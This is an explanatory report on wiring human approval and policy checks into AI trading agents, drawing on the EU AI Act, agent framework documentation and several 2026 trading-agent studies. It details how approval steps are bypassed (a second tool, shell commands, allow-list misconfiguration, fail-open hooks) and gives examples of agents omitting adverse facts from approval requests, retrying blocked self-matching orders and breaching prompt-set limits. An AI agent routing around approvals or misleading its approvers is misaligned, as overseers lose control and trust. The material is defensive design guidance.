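If the value is missing, the officer should not be able to approve the order, since Citigroup's most relevant warning was useless without it. Any explanation from the agent should appear below these facts and be clearly labeled, because a language model can write a persuasive justification for a bad order. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages from its classifier's input for this reason.

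A firm can use the method of the Claude Code study to measure how well its reviews work. From time to time, it can put an obviously faulty order that can't reach the broker in the officer's queue and record whether the officer rejects it. The officer should know that such tests happen but not when.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those used in certain sensitive areas or built into certain regulated products. Under the text published in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people responsible must be able to:

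- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

The article requires measures that match the system's risks and level of autonomy. It does not generally require a person to approve each action in advance, but for some actions only prior approval may be enough. For example, being able to reverse an output helps little once a system has sold shares to someone else. On automation bias, the article refers only to awareness of the tendency, which does not guarantee that a reviewer will read the 51st request as carefully as the first.

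Remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, is the exception because it requires an approval step. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before an organisation acts on it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

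A firm cannot avoid these duties by adding a human reviewer. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not stop a system from being high-risk. An agent that trades shares for its own firm would probably not be high-risk anyway. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives examples of high-risk areas, including biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and migration, but not trading.

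Article 14 does not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* set its start date at 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed sensitive areas and 2 August 2028 for those that are high-risk because of the products they belong to. Systems already on the market by the relevant date will generally be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change.

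## How agent software connects rules and approvals to tool calls

An approval step can hold an order only if the agent's software sends the order to it. Developers can make that connection in the agent's prompt, in the framework that runs the agent, in the code of each tool, in a gateway between the agent and its tools, or in the system that holds the firm's broker account. A check closer to the broker usually covers more of the routes an order can take, but it has less information about what the agent is trying to do.

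### Five places for the same check

Suppose the trading agent proposes its $320,000 purchase through a tool called `place_order`. What happens next depends on where the developers put the check.

| Place | What happens to the order | Routes covered | Who can switch it off | If it crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The model reads the rule and may or may not ask for approval | None reliably | Anyone who can edit the prompt | There is nothing to crash, but the rule can drop out of a long conversation |
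| Framework callback | The framework receives the tool call and runs the check before the tool | Tool calls that this framework passes to the callback | The agent's developers | Depends on the framework and its settings |
| Tool wrapper | `place_order` queries the policy engine before it contacts the broker | Every program that calls `place_order` | The tool's developers | The order stops, unless the code catches the error and carries on |
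| Gateway | A separate service receives the order and queries the engine | Every agent whose tools are behind the gateway | The team that runs the gateway | Orders stop, unless the agent has another way to reach the broker |
| Account or signing key | The component that holds the broker credential queries the engine before using it | Every order that uses this credential, including retries and scheduled jobs | Whoever administers the account | No orders go out, and neither do cancellations |

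The people who build the agent can remove a check in any of the first three places, sometimes by changing one option while working on something else. A gateway or account system often belongs to another team, so they would need that team's help to remove a check there. The last two places are therefore better for a required review, though the first three are still useful for catching a bad order sooner.

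Checks inside tools are often missing. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automated scan of six well-known open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the language model without validating it. The scan looked for security faults, so it doesn't show how many of those tools should have required human approval.

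### Checks that finish after the order has gone

A framework is a library that sends the conversation to the model, receives its tool calls and runs the tools. OpenAI's framework, the Agents SDK (software development kit), has automatic checks called guardrails, some of which cannot hold an order.

Input guardrails check the user's message. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, they ran alongside the agent by default in the JavaScript version as of 19 March 2026. If the guardrail needs two seconds and the model calls `place_order` after one, the broker can receive the order before the guardrail stops the run. Developers can make the model wait by setting `runInParallel` to false. Even then, the guardrail checks only the message, so if the user writes "bring the portfolio back to its targets", it doesn't check a $320,000 purchase the model makes in response.

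Input guardrails also run only for the first agent in a chain, as OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* still stated on 25 November 2026. If a research agent hands a task to the trading agent, the trading agent's input guardrail doesn't run. Output guardrails check the final answer, and by then the agent has usually placed its orders.

Tool guardrails are more useful here, because they run before each call to a particular tool and can reject the call. In March 2026 they covered only "function tools", which developers define in their own code. They did not cover tools that run on OpenAI's servers, or built-in tools that control a computer, run shell commands or edit files. By May, OpenAI also listed handoffs between agents as an exception. An agent with shell access and a broker credential could therefore place an order from the command line without triggering the guardrail on `place_order`.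 In November, OpenAI advised putting validation next to the tool that causes the side effect.

### Approving a tool instead of an order

Approvals in the Agents SDK are separate from guardrails. A developer sets `needsApproval` on a tool, either for every call or through a function that reads the arguments and returns true for orders above $250,000. The SDK evaluated this setting just before the tool ran, according to the JavaScript edition of OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* as of 14 April 2026. If the call needed approval, the SDK paused the run and returned the call to the firm's application for a decision. Approvals also worked for agents later in the chain, which input guardrails do not cover.

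The SDK can pause a tool call for approval, but the application has to involve the officer. OpenAI's short code example from November prints "Approval required" with the tool's name and then approves the call on the next line. This is reasonable for a demonstration, but a developer who copies it will have an approval step that involves no human.

An ordinary approval covers a single call, as the Python edition of OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* stated on 5 February 2026. The approver can also choose "always approve", which in the April JavaScript edition covers further calls to the same tool for the rest of the run. If the officer chooses it for the 4,000-share order, the agent can then buy 40,000 shares without another pause. A firm that wants a decision on each large order should leave this option off the officer's screen.

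A different weakness in LangChain's approval feature can attach an approval to the wrong tool call. The feature is middleware, code that runs after the model replies and before any tool runs. By default, it collects all the calls from one model reply that need approval into a single request, and the application answers with an ordered list of decisions. If the officer's screen sorts the orders by value and the application returns the decisions in that sequence, an approval can end up on the wrong order. From version 1.4.6, developers can choose a "per_call" mode, in which each decision carries the identifier of its request.

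### When an earlier rule skips the callback

Anthropic's framework, the Claude Agent SDK, has several places for a check, and their sequence matters. As of 24 November 2026, Anthropic described these steps for each tool call:

1. Hooks, which are functions the developers write, can deny the call.
2. Deny rules block any call they match.
3. Ask rules send any call they match to an approval callback named `canUseTool`.
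4. The permission mode can approve whole classes of calls.
5. Allow rules approve any call they match.
6. A call that is still undecided goes to `canUseTool`.

The setting `allowed_tools` lists tools that the SDK approves in advance. Suppose the developers write a callback that asks the risk officer for approval, but also add `place_order` to `allowed_tools` because they think it lists the tools the agent may use. The SDK then approves the order at step 5, and the officer never receives it. Anthropic's documentation warns prominently about this. The TypeScript SDK also prints a warning when it detects such a configuration, but it doesn't block anything and cannot detect allow rules in a settings file.

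The name also causes the opposite mistake. In `bypassPermissions` mode, the SDK approves nearly every call, including calls to tools that aren't on the list, but a developer who lists only the `Read` tool may think that the agent can use no others.

An ask rule is a safer place for the approval requirement because it sends the call to the callback even in that mode. However, an ask rule in the project's settings file has no effect if a developer specifies which settings to load and leaves out the project's. The SDK reads that file by default.

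### Tools that nobody listed

If a developer later gives the agent another order tool and forgets to require approval for it, some frameworks will run the tool without pausing. The AI SDK, another framework for building agents, did this by default as of July 2026, according to AI SDK's *Tool Approvals*. Other frameworks ask for approval or refuse to run a tool that has no rule.

| Software | Date or version | What happens to the new tool |
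|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | April 2026 | It runs, because only tools with an approval setting cause a pause |
| AI SDK | July 2026 | It runs, if the AI SDK itself executes the tool |
| LangChain middleware | Version 1.4.6 | It has no approval setting, so developers should assume that it runs and test this |
| Claude Agent SDK | November 2026 | In default mode, a call that needs approval goes to the callback, and the SDK denies it if nothing approves it |
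| Gateway using Cedar | Cedar 4.11.0 | The gateway denies the call, unless a broader rule permits it |

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy, discussed earlier, connects Cedar rules to a gateway. Cedar refuses calls by default, which is the safest behaviour in the table, but a rule that permits the agent to use every tool also permits tools that developers add later. If a developer connects a new tool directly to the agent, the gateway never receives the call.

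Cedar returns only "allow" or "deny", so requiring human approval takes extra work. In AWS's refund example, the rule reads the amount from the tool call's arguments, which the agent fills in. If the firm added an argument called `approved`, the agent could set it to true itself. A better design forbids the agent's identity from placing large orders. The approval step has its own identity and places the order after the officer approves it.

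### Two tools, one order

The second order tool creates a gap even if the first is set up perfectly. In this pseudocode, `place_order` asks for approval above $250,000, but `rebalance` can send the same order without asking:

```
tool place_order(order):
    needs_approval = (order.value > 250000)
    broker.send(order)

tool rebalance(targets):
    for order in orders_to_reach(targets):
        broker.send(order)
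```

If the agent calls `rebalance` with a target that requires 4,000 more shares, the $320,000 order goes straight to the broker. The agent may choose `rebalance` simply because the name fits the task, without trying to avoid the officer.

Adding `needs_approval` to the second tool would fix this case but not a third tool. The corrected version moves the check into one function that both tools have to use:

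```
tool place_order(order):
    submit(order)

tool rebalance(targets):
    for order in orders_to_reach(targets):
        submit(order)

function submit(order):
    verdict = engine.check(order)
    if verdict == "allow":
        broker.send(order)
    else if verdict == "require approval":
        hold_for_officer(order)
    else:
        reject(order)
```

After the officer approves, the approval step calls `submit` again, and the engine returns "allow" because it finds an approval for exactly this order. If the engine crashes, the function stops before it reaches `broker.send`. The design works only if no other code can use the broker credential.

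Tallam lists this kind of gap as one of seven threats to agents in production and calls it "approval evasion". It occurs when a rule requires approval for a named action but the agent can get the same result through another. Tallam proposes attaching approval to the capability, here the power to send an order, so that every tool that needs that power triggers the review.

The same problem arises with files. As of 21 November 2026, Anthropic gave an example of a hook that stops the agent from changing a secrets file through the `Write` and `Edit` tools. The hook doesn't run if the agent writes to that file with a shell command. Anthropic recommends a sandbox to restrict what such commands can do while running.

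### When the check crashes

A hook in the Claude Agent SDK can fail open or closed, depending on whether it crashes or times out. As of 21 November 2026, if a pre-tool hook crashed, the SDK by default continued with the remaining steps. An allow rule for `place_order` would then let the order through unchecked. If the hook timed out, by default after ten minutes, the SDK blocked the call.

Developers can set `onFailure` to "block" so that a crash also blocks the call. This doesn't help if the hook's own code catches the error and returns an empty answer, because the SDK treats an empty answer as neither approving nor blocking the call. Many programmers catch errors out of habit to keep a program running, so a reviewer should check the hook's code for this.

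Software updates can also change what happens after a failure. According to OpenAI's *Release process/changelog*, as of 25 May 2026, version 0.8.0 of the Python Agents SDK changed how the SDK handles failures in tools on local servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Previously, such a failure ended the run. Since 0.8.0, the SDK can by default return the error to the model and continue the run.

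That helps when a weather service is down. But if `place_order` fails because it cannot reach the policy engine, the model may read the error and try `rebalance` instead. The firm can restore the old behaviour with a setting. It should also include the framework's version in the configuration that reviewers approve, since an update can change a default without any edit to the agent's code.

### Observing an action and stopping it

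Tallam's five-plane architecture, a design for controlling agents in large organisations, distinguishes mediation from enforcement. Mediation means that the policy software observes what is happening and evaluates the rules. Enforcement means that it changes what happens, for example by blocking or altering the action. An engine in log-only mode checks every order against the rules but doesn't hold or change any of them, so it mediates without enforcing.

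Tallam's "mediation" is weaker than Saltzer and Schroeder's "complete mediation", which denies access to a program that fails the check. Tallam argues that the engine is present at every observable point, so no violation there can go undetected. This coverage guarantee does not mean that the engine would prevent a violation such as an unapproved purchase.

A firm has good reason to let its policy engine observe more actions than the firm intends to block. Suppose the agent reads a confidential file about a takeover and an hour later proposes to buy the target company's shares. The order looks ordinary by itself, so the engine can recognise the problem only if it also observed the agent reading the file, even though it had no reason to block that action.

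Tallam places checks at seven points in the agent's loop. The fifth is the moment a tool call leaves the system, and after that the software can only try to undo the call's effects. Tallam's design normally blocks an action if a required control fails, but it lets some low-stakes actions proceed before every control has confirmed, and reverses them if one then fails. A firm cannot reverse a share purchase this way, so the officer's approval has to be one of the controls that must confirm before the purchase proceeds.

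### How much time a check adds

Nian and colleagues tested Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call after the model has chosen it and before the tool runs. Aegis extracts the text in the call's arguments, scans it for signs of danger and checks the call against the firm's policies. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a human reviewer.

Aegis supports 14 agent frameworks across Python, JavaScript and Go. In tests, it blocked all 48 attacks that the researchers selected, and it wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, such as database queries and file reads. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call. The delay was at most 14.7 milliseconds for 95% of the calls and 23.1 milliseconds for 99%. These times include the round trip to the checking service, but not waiting for a human.

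A language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so a check that takes 8.3 milliseconds adds less than 1%. Speed is therefore a poor reason to leave an agent's orders unchecked. The delay matters more for orders leaving a fast router. Checking them one at a time, at 8.3 milliseconds each, would let through about 120 orders a second, while Knight's router made about 1,500 trades a second. A router needs a simpler check that runs on the same machine. The core of Tallam's engine evaluates a request in less than 10 microseconds, which suggests that the rules themselves can be checked quickly.

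The Aegis results, including the blocking of all 48 attacks, apply only to calls that reached Aegis. *Auditable Agents* does not test whether an agent could act without going through Aegis.

Another set of timings revealed such a route by accident. *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) measured the checks in a product called FIA Workbench, which can run an agent on an open task or take it through a fixed procedure. On open tasks, the approval check took a median of 1.27 milliseconds. During a procedure for writing a quarterly report, the researchers collected 130 timings of a check for data leaks and none of the approval check. The software called the approval check only in the code for open tasks, so tool calls inside a procedure never reached it. That may be acceptable if someone approved the whole procedure beforehand. Otherwise, a tool that needs permission on an open task can run without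 it in a procedure.

### What a gateway can and cannot see

The main appeal of a gateway is that it works with any framework. A firm can write its rules once and apply them to every agent behind the gateway, without access to the agents' code or prompts. This matters most for agents it buys from other companies. Forrester's *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?*, a 2026 analysis by a technology research company, agrees with much of this argument. Blocking an agent's access to a system prevents it from doing damage through that system, whatever it plans.

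Forrester objects that a gateway receives tool calls but not the plan behind them. For example, an agent limited to $1,000 per payment could pay $5,000 in five payments.

As with the split share order described earlier, a rule that also counts previous payments can catch this without access to the plan. Forrester describes another solution, in which the software links each payment to an invoice and accepts only one per invoice.

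Other failures are harder for the gateway to catch. In another of Forrester's examples, an agent asks a manager to approve a supplier. It mentions the low price, the fast delivery and the existing relationship, but leaves out a pending lawsuit and a failed quality audit. The gateway would send this request to the right person and record the approval correctly, but the manager would have based the decision on misleading information.

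Holding a single order for approval can also cause trouble when the order is part of a larger plan. Suppose the agent wants to buy $300,000 of one bank's shares and sell short $240,000 of another's, so that a fall in the whole sector would do little harm. The gateway holds the purchase but lets the short sale through because the short sale is below the threshold. If the officer then rejects the purchase, the firm is left with a short position without the purchase meant to offset it.

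Alternatively, the agent can submit its plan before acting, and the software can block the plan, send it to a human or restrict what the agent may do. Forrester considers this approach the most likely to become a common standard, but notes that it works only if the agent follows the plan. It is also difficult to convert agents' varied plans into a form that software can check, and some purchased agents don't reveal their plans.

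Forrester recommends combining controls on credentials with checks on plans or behaviour where possible. For the two bank trades, the officer could approve or reject the pair together. The gateway would then check each order against the approved plan and hold any that was not part of it, including the short sale if the agent tried to send it early.

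## What trading-agent studies from 2026 found

Knight, Merrill Lynch and Citigroup all had accidents with conventional trading software. In 2026, several groups published records of language-model agents that traded for weeks or months, and these records show similar faults. Some faults occur because a control exists but isn't connected to the action it should stop. Connecting the control fixes these, but not the others, in which every component works as its developers intended and the decision is still bad.

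### How AllPath checks its agent

AllPath is a personal trading agent that Zhang has operated since August 2026. It trades in a paper account, where the broker simulates purchases and sales at live market prices. A second account mirrors Zhang's real holdings but never sends an order, so Zhang places any approved trade by hand.

Each strategy is a text file with four parts: the reason for holding the position, the trading rules, an authorisation level and a status. A rule might be to sell all the shares if their price falls below $170. Every 15 to 60 minutes during market hours, a program that uses no language model compares live prices with the rules of each active strategy. When a rule's condition is met, the authorisation level determines whether the program notifies Zhang, queues an order for approval or sends the order immediately.

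Every order first goes through a risk gate written in ordinary code. The gate caps the value of each order and the number of trades per day. For option purchases, it also caps the price paid and the account's total exposure to options.

The value caps never block an order that closes an option position. Zhang argues that closing reduces risk, and that trapping someone in a losing position is itself a hazard. This is sensible, but the cap on daily trades still applies to closing orders, so it could block one on a busy day. Closing an option also increases risk if the option protects other holdings, as when an investor has bought the right to sell shares at a fixed price.

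Each night, a language model reviews the day and may propose changes to the strategies. It can read market data and write notes, but it has no tool for placing orders or approving anything. The software applies a proposed revision only if it passes three checks:

- The current strategy file is byte-identical to the one the agent worked from, meaning that not a single character has changed.
- The revision has a higher version number than the current file.
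- Only the reasoning and the trading rules have changed. The authorisation level and the status are frozen.

The first check prevents an old proposal from undoing a newer change. Suppose the agent drafts a new profit target while the file contains a stop at $140, and Zhang then raises the stop to $150. If the software later applied the agent's draft, it would set the new target but also return the stop to $140. A review of AllPath's code found a fault of this kind before it reached the live system.

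The agent can't move itself from asking for approval to trading automatically, because the authorisation level is frozen, and freezing the status stops it from switching off a strategy's monitoring. But the agent can still change what a rule does. If a strategy already has automatic authorisation and the software applies revisions without review, a new rule can trigger a trade before any human has seen the rule or the order, with only the risk gate's caps to limit it.

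### Stop-losses that nobody had armed

In the AllPath failure that Zhang found most instructive, all four live strategies stayed in "draft" status for days, and the program that monitors prices skips drafts. Their stop-losses, which sell a holding when its price falls to a set level, could not trigger. Every page of the interface showed the strategies as normal, and Zhang had to find the problem manually. The agent could not have fixed it because only the operator can activate a strategy.

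A pre-trade gate can't catch this failure because it only checks orders, and a stop-loss that never triggers doesn't produce one. Zhang instead changed the display so that an unmonitored strategy has a permanent "not monitored" label on every page, and a status line shows the time of the last price check. These changes make the problem easy to see, but they still depend on someone looking at the display.

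The second silent failure was in a strategy for buying Nvidia shares in stages. Its rules included caps such as `position_weight < 12`, meant to stop buying once the shares reached 12% of the portfolio. But the software measured weight as a fraction, so 12% was 0.12. Even if the portfolio held only Nvidia, the weight would be 1, so the condition was always true and the cap had no effect. The approval rule that compared 320 with 250,000 had the same kind of fault.

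The agent itself pointed out this mismatch in its first revision and proposed caps of 0.16 and 0.2, which Zhang approved. None of the order checks would have caught the mismatch, because each purchase could be small enough to pass.

In a third incident, while the options market was closed, the broker's system returned a success code but no order number for several orders. AllPath recorded the orders as submitted, although they did not exist. Each of the five rules behind them could trigger only once before someone re-armed it by hand, so all five had become inactive without any trades taking place. Zhang discovered this by reading the system's journal.

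Success codes are often unreliable. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) found that 14.9% of tool calls in one test had failed even though the connection reported success.

### Thirteen days without working stops

Hygentra, which develops trading agents, had stops that worked until a configuration change disconnected them. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (Naja, Odtallah and colleagues, 2026) studied four of the company's agents, which traded mainly cryptocurrencies. The agents closed 2,627 positions between 12 February and 27 August 2026, of which 2,144 were simulated and 483 involved real orders, all placed from 21 July onwards.

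For each position, a language model chose what to trade and set a stop and a profit target, and a separate trading engine carried out the purchases and sales. From 13 to 25 August, a configuration flag set intentionally during an infrastructure migration prevented the engine from executing any stops or targets. The company was already placing real orders, and Bitcoin rose by more than 7% on two days in that period.

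The trade log contains an opening stop for all 2,627 positions, including those that were open while no stop could work. An auditor who checked only that each position had a stop would have found nothing wrong.

During the outage, 30 positions closed through jobs that matched the company's records to the exchange's, instead of through the agents' normal stops and targets. The figures below show how the results change when those positions are removed. Each figure is the sum of the percentage returns on individual trades, in percentage points, not the return on an account.

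| Agent | Strategy | All trades | Without the 30 outage trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-2 | Bets on price reversals | +148.8 | Still positive |
| Agent-4 | Follows trends | +37.0 | +29.6 |
| Agent-3 | Trades when prices leave their recent range | +9.9 | −4.7 |
| Agent-1 | Short-term momentum | −64.9 | Still negative |

The outage trades improved the results of Agent-3 and Agent-4, and they account for Agent-3's entire profit. Three of the four agents finished ahead, or two if the outage trades are excluded.

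The outage barely shows in the study's main measure of loss control. Over the whole period, 97.5% of the agents' losses, measured by size, fell within the declared stops. But that percentage also depends on the market, because a position that gains value never needs its stop, and nobody learns that the stop was off. When the engine resumed, it also recorded some old stops at their declared levels, so the log may understate the losses if prices had already moved past those levels.

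Naja and colleagues kept the 30 trades in their main results because removing a period after seeing its outcome can bias a study. That is a good reason when measuring profit, but to judge how well the stops worked, it is better to separate the days they were on from those they were off.

The authors work at Hygentra, which sells agents to investors and brokers and paid for the study. They disclosed the outage and the less favourable results, and they published the trades so that others can repeat the calculations. Outsiders still rely on the company for a complete and accurate log.

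Most of these trades used simulated money, so they are better evidence about whether an agent's controls are connected correctly than about how much it would earn. A stop that was never armed fails the same way with real money, but simulated profits are a weaker guide to real ones. In the paper trades that Barton and colleagues studied, every order filled at the current market price, and the simulator closed failing leveraged positions about twice as late as the real exchange would have. Paper trading also provides little evidence about how a person approves orders under financial stress. Zhang notes that real losses might make an operator either more careful or too quick to intervene.

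### Controls that the order software did not use

Protection can also fail for individual positions. Barton and colleagues studied two groups of agents from the same laboratory. In the first, 3,505 accounts traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days. The second made mostly simulated trades from June to August 2026. Its agents could attach a trigger to close a position at a set price, but a quota error blocked many of these triggers. In one 48-hour period, 24 of the 35 positions that opened successfully had no trigger.

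The position could open even when its protection had failed. Barton and colleagues recommend a single operation that opens the position and its protection together, or opens neither. A firm could do the same in its own order software by rejecting any purchase unless the broker has accepted its stop order.

A setting with the same name can also be binding in one system and advisory in another. Both groups gave users a slider for how often an agent should trade. In the first group, the slider kept trading within bounds even when the user's written strategy called for more, while in the second, the written strategy routinely overrode the slider. A user who switched systems would have had no reason to expect this difference.

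In *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, Wang and Saxena (2026) examined 26 options-trading systems for language models. The broker Webull's agent interface included code that limits the value and quantity of an order, but neither of the routines that validate option orders called it, so the limits had no effect on options.

Ten of the 22 systems that could place orders enforced a pre-trade limit outside the model. Seventeen of the 26 systems could trade without a mandatory human step. Wang and Saxena scored only published code and documentation, so they may have missed further checks that some brokers run on their own servers. Still, a firm connecting an agent to one of these interfaces should not assume that someone else's software will hold back a large order.

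### Why a limit on each order misses the total

A rule that checks each order separately can miss a large total, as with the split share order described earlier. This can also happen when the trading firm's agent isn't dividing up a larger purchase. Suppose the agent reviews the market every hour and each time decides to buy another $200,000 of the same share. After eight hours it has bought $1.6 million, though no order reached the $250,000 approval threshold and each decision may look reasonable on its own.

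A cumulative limit restricts the total:

current holding + outstanding orders + proposed order ≤ cap

Suppose the cap is $1 million, the firm owns $700,000 of the share, and a $200,000 order is outstanding. Another $200,000 order would bring the total to $1.1 million, so the enforcement point holds it. If the software ignored the outstanding order, it would calculate $900,000 and release the new one. Knight's position limits ignored outstanding orders.

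AllPath's risk gate caps the value of each order and the number of trades per day, which limits how many shares it can buy in a day but not how many it can accumulate over a month. The weight caps that were supposed to limit the total were in the Nvidia strategy instead, and they never worked.

A cumulative limit also has to count positions across all of an agent's runs. Hygentra allowed each agent at most five open positions, but the study counted them separately for each trading run. From May, each agent had two runs at once, so it could hold ten positions without either run exceeding its limit. In the second runs, 31% of positions duplicated an asset and direction that the same agent already held in the first.

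One run, Agent-2, broke its own limit of five open positions. It reached seven and stayed above five for 28 days in February and March. Naja and colleagues report this, but they also describe the limit as "enforced rather than intended". If software had checked the limit before every purchase, the sixth position should not have opened. They do not explain the breach, but they say the agent's prompt set the maximum, and a limit in a prompt is only an instruction to the model. Agent-2 went on to have the best results of the four, so its profits did not reveal the problem.

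If the firm holds $900,000 of a share and the price rises by 20%, the holding grows to $1.08 million and exceeds the cap without any new order passing through the enforcement point. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey, therefore separates order-size checks before a trade from continuous monitoring of total exposure. A firm needs both, and it has to decide beforehand whether the monitor may sell shares or only alert someone.

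For options, even the total value of the orders can be a poor measure of risk. Someone who sells a call option promises to deliver shares at a fixed price, however high the market price goes. Unless the seller owns the shares or has other protection, the possible loss has no upper limit, even on a small order. Wang and Saxena found 13 systems that could reach such a loss, four of which enforced a cap on order size. A better check calculates the worst possible loss before the order goes out. Of the 22 systems that could trade, only four did this.

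### What pre-trade gates cost

Gates also block some useful trades. In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in a simulated market with two Anthropic language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They ran 1,680 sessions, each representing 12 minutes of trading. Once a minute, the model received the current prices, its open orders and the reasons for any rejections, and replied with new orders.

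The models had one of two legitimate tasks. In some sessions, they had to buy 40 lots (a lot is a standard trading unit) at a low cost. In others they acted as a market maker, which offers to buy and sell at the same time and earns the difference between the two prices. The researchers replayed the same market conditions with different controls:

- With no gate, the models faced only a basic limit on their overall position.
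- The per-order gate also rejected orders that were too large, that would add a third price level on one side, or that would trade against the model's own open orders.
- The aggregate gate added a cap on the total quantity of open orders on each side.

Surveillance rules then checked the trades for suspicious patterns and flagged only self-matching, in which a trader's new order trades with that trader's own earlier order. This can make a market look busier than it is. As a market maker without a gate, Sonnet matched its own orders in 10 of 30 sessions. A one-sentence reminder about conduct reduced this to two of 30. Haiku matched its own orders in three of 240 sessions, with and without the reminder. With either gate, self-matching stopped.

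The aggregate gate also reduced Sonnet's two-sided fills by about 15%, or 3.2 lots per session. Two-sided fills are the smaller of the amounts bought and sold, so they measure how much the market maker traded in both directions. Most of this reduction probably came from the gate's other limits rather than from preventing self-matches. Of the gate's 89 rejections, 63 were for using too many price levels, 16 were for self-matches and nine were for exceeding the cap on total quantity.

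A firm that only wants to prevent self-matching might therefore avoid much of the fall in fills by dropping the limit on price levels. This is a guess, because the study didn't test Sonnet with the self-match check alone, but the firm can easily test it. It needs to record the reason for each rejection, because the number of fills alone wouldn't show which check caused the fall.

How much the controls reduce trading also depends on the trader and the task. As a market maker, Haiku had about the same fills with and without the gates. On the buying task, the cap on total quantity lowered the share of the order that Haiku completed by five percentage points. The conduct reminder reduced Haiku's fills as a market maker by 2.8 lots per session and had no measurable benefit, because Haiku rarely matched its own orders even without the reminder.

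Nandi and colleagues also tested simple trading programs without language models. The standard cap on total quantity had almost no effect on two programs that bought shares gradually. Halving the cap reduced the share of the order those programs completed by 20 and 8 percentage points and almost completely excluded two large market makers. One of those market makers had lost 31% of its volume under the standard cap with no clear change in profit, so Sonnet's 15% fall in fills does not imply a 15% loss of money.

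The simulation is better evidence of cause than a live record would be, because each comparison uses the same market conditions with and without a gate. The size of the effect may differ elsewhere, because the simulated market had one asset and a constant supply of other traders' orders, and the researchers excluded the 7% to 8% of sessions in which a model gave an unreadable reply. A firm should therefore measure the effect of its own gates rather than rely on the 15% figure.

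The absence of alerts also doesn't show whether the model learned to behave better, because the gates rejected exactly the orders that would have set off the self-match alert. Sonnet's 16 rejected attempts show that it kept trying to place such orders.

Waiting for human approval can also worsen the price of a trade. In a note in AllPath's memory, the agent wrote that approvals took roughly 20 to 120 minutes and that some orders filled at worse prices as a result. In one case, a rule to sell shares of the chipmaker Micron above $1,050 ended in a sale at $1,038. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, rank an agent's own account as weaker evidence than independent records, but this claim is plausible and easy to check against the broker's fills. Only 12 share orders went through AllPath's approval queue, and Zhang approved 11 of them, so the average cost of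 waiting remains unknown.

### Reviewing revisions before and after they apply

Zhang compared two ways of handling the agent's changes to its own strategies. From 11 to 27 August, every revision from the nightly review waited for Zhang's approval. Zhang approved four of the six revisions and rejected two. The median wait was 8.8 hours, and waits ranged from 11 minutes to 80.7 hours, the longest over a weekend. Because the review runs after the market closes, waiting until the next morning for a decision often does little harm.

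Both rejected revisions had passed all the code checks. Chip shares had risen, so strategies that bought only after a price drop could no longer buy, and the agent proposed buying near the current price. Zhang thought the industry was cyclical and preferred to wait for prices to fall. Checks on file versions or frozen fields could not settle this disagreement about the market. The study doesn't show who was right. Zhang recorded the reason for the rejections from memory some weeks later.

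From the evening of 27 August to 2 October, the software automatically applied 56 nightly revisions, each within about two minutes. The code checks rejected none, but they would accept even a terrible trading rule if it had the right version number and didn't change the frozen fields.

The 56 revisions added 19 rules. Zhang removed 11 of them, after a median of eight days, through a separate chat agent whose proposals still needed approval. The 11 were not independent mistakes, because four of them came from one idea, a rule for selling options that the revising agent had added to four strategies on the same night. Zhang may also have removed some rules as part of a wider reorganisation.

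Human review still took place, but about a week after a rule took effect instead of a few hours before. An unsuitable rule could trigger trades in the meantime, and deleting it would not undo them. Zhang used simulated money, so such trades cost nothing. A firm trading real money could let the agent tighten existing limits automatically but require human approval for new rules that can trigger purchases.

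AllPath also had a circuit breaker that would have required human approval again if the account fell too far below its peak value. The breaker never tripped, so its behaviour in a real loss is unknown.

The comparison can't establish which arrangement is safer. The two periods came one after the other in different market conditions, and the same person built the system, operated it and co-wrote the study. The comparison does show that a person can reject a revision that passes every automated check, and that an attentive operator can find faults the checks miss. But the list of incidents contains only those someone noticed, and a risk officer responsible for 50 agents may not read each journal as closely as Zhang did.

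### Telling wiring from judgment

After a loss, an investigator can ask whether the outcome would have been different if every control had worked as written. Answering that usually requires good records, and Ren and colleagues found no trading-agent study that recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision. But an ordinary trade log is sometimes enough to answer the question.

Naja and colleagues recalculated the results of Agent-1, the agent that lost money, as if its stops had worked perfectly and limited every loss to the declared level. Its average result improved from −0.043% to −0.023% per trade, which is still a loss. Agent-1 won 42.5% of its trades but needed to win 44.6% to break even at its usual win and loss sizes. That gap is small enough to be chance. If it is real, the problem is the agent's choice of trades, which better stops would not fix.

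Other failures look like bad judgment but come from a setting. Barton and colleagues divided their second group's positions into six bands by market volatility. The agents' median leverage, the size of a position relative to the money backing it, was five times in every band. Leverage depended mainly on how users had configured their agents, including a slider for risk tolerance, so the trades alone are weak evidence that the models didn't understand risk.

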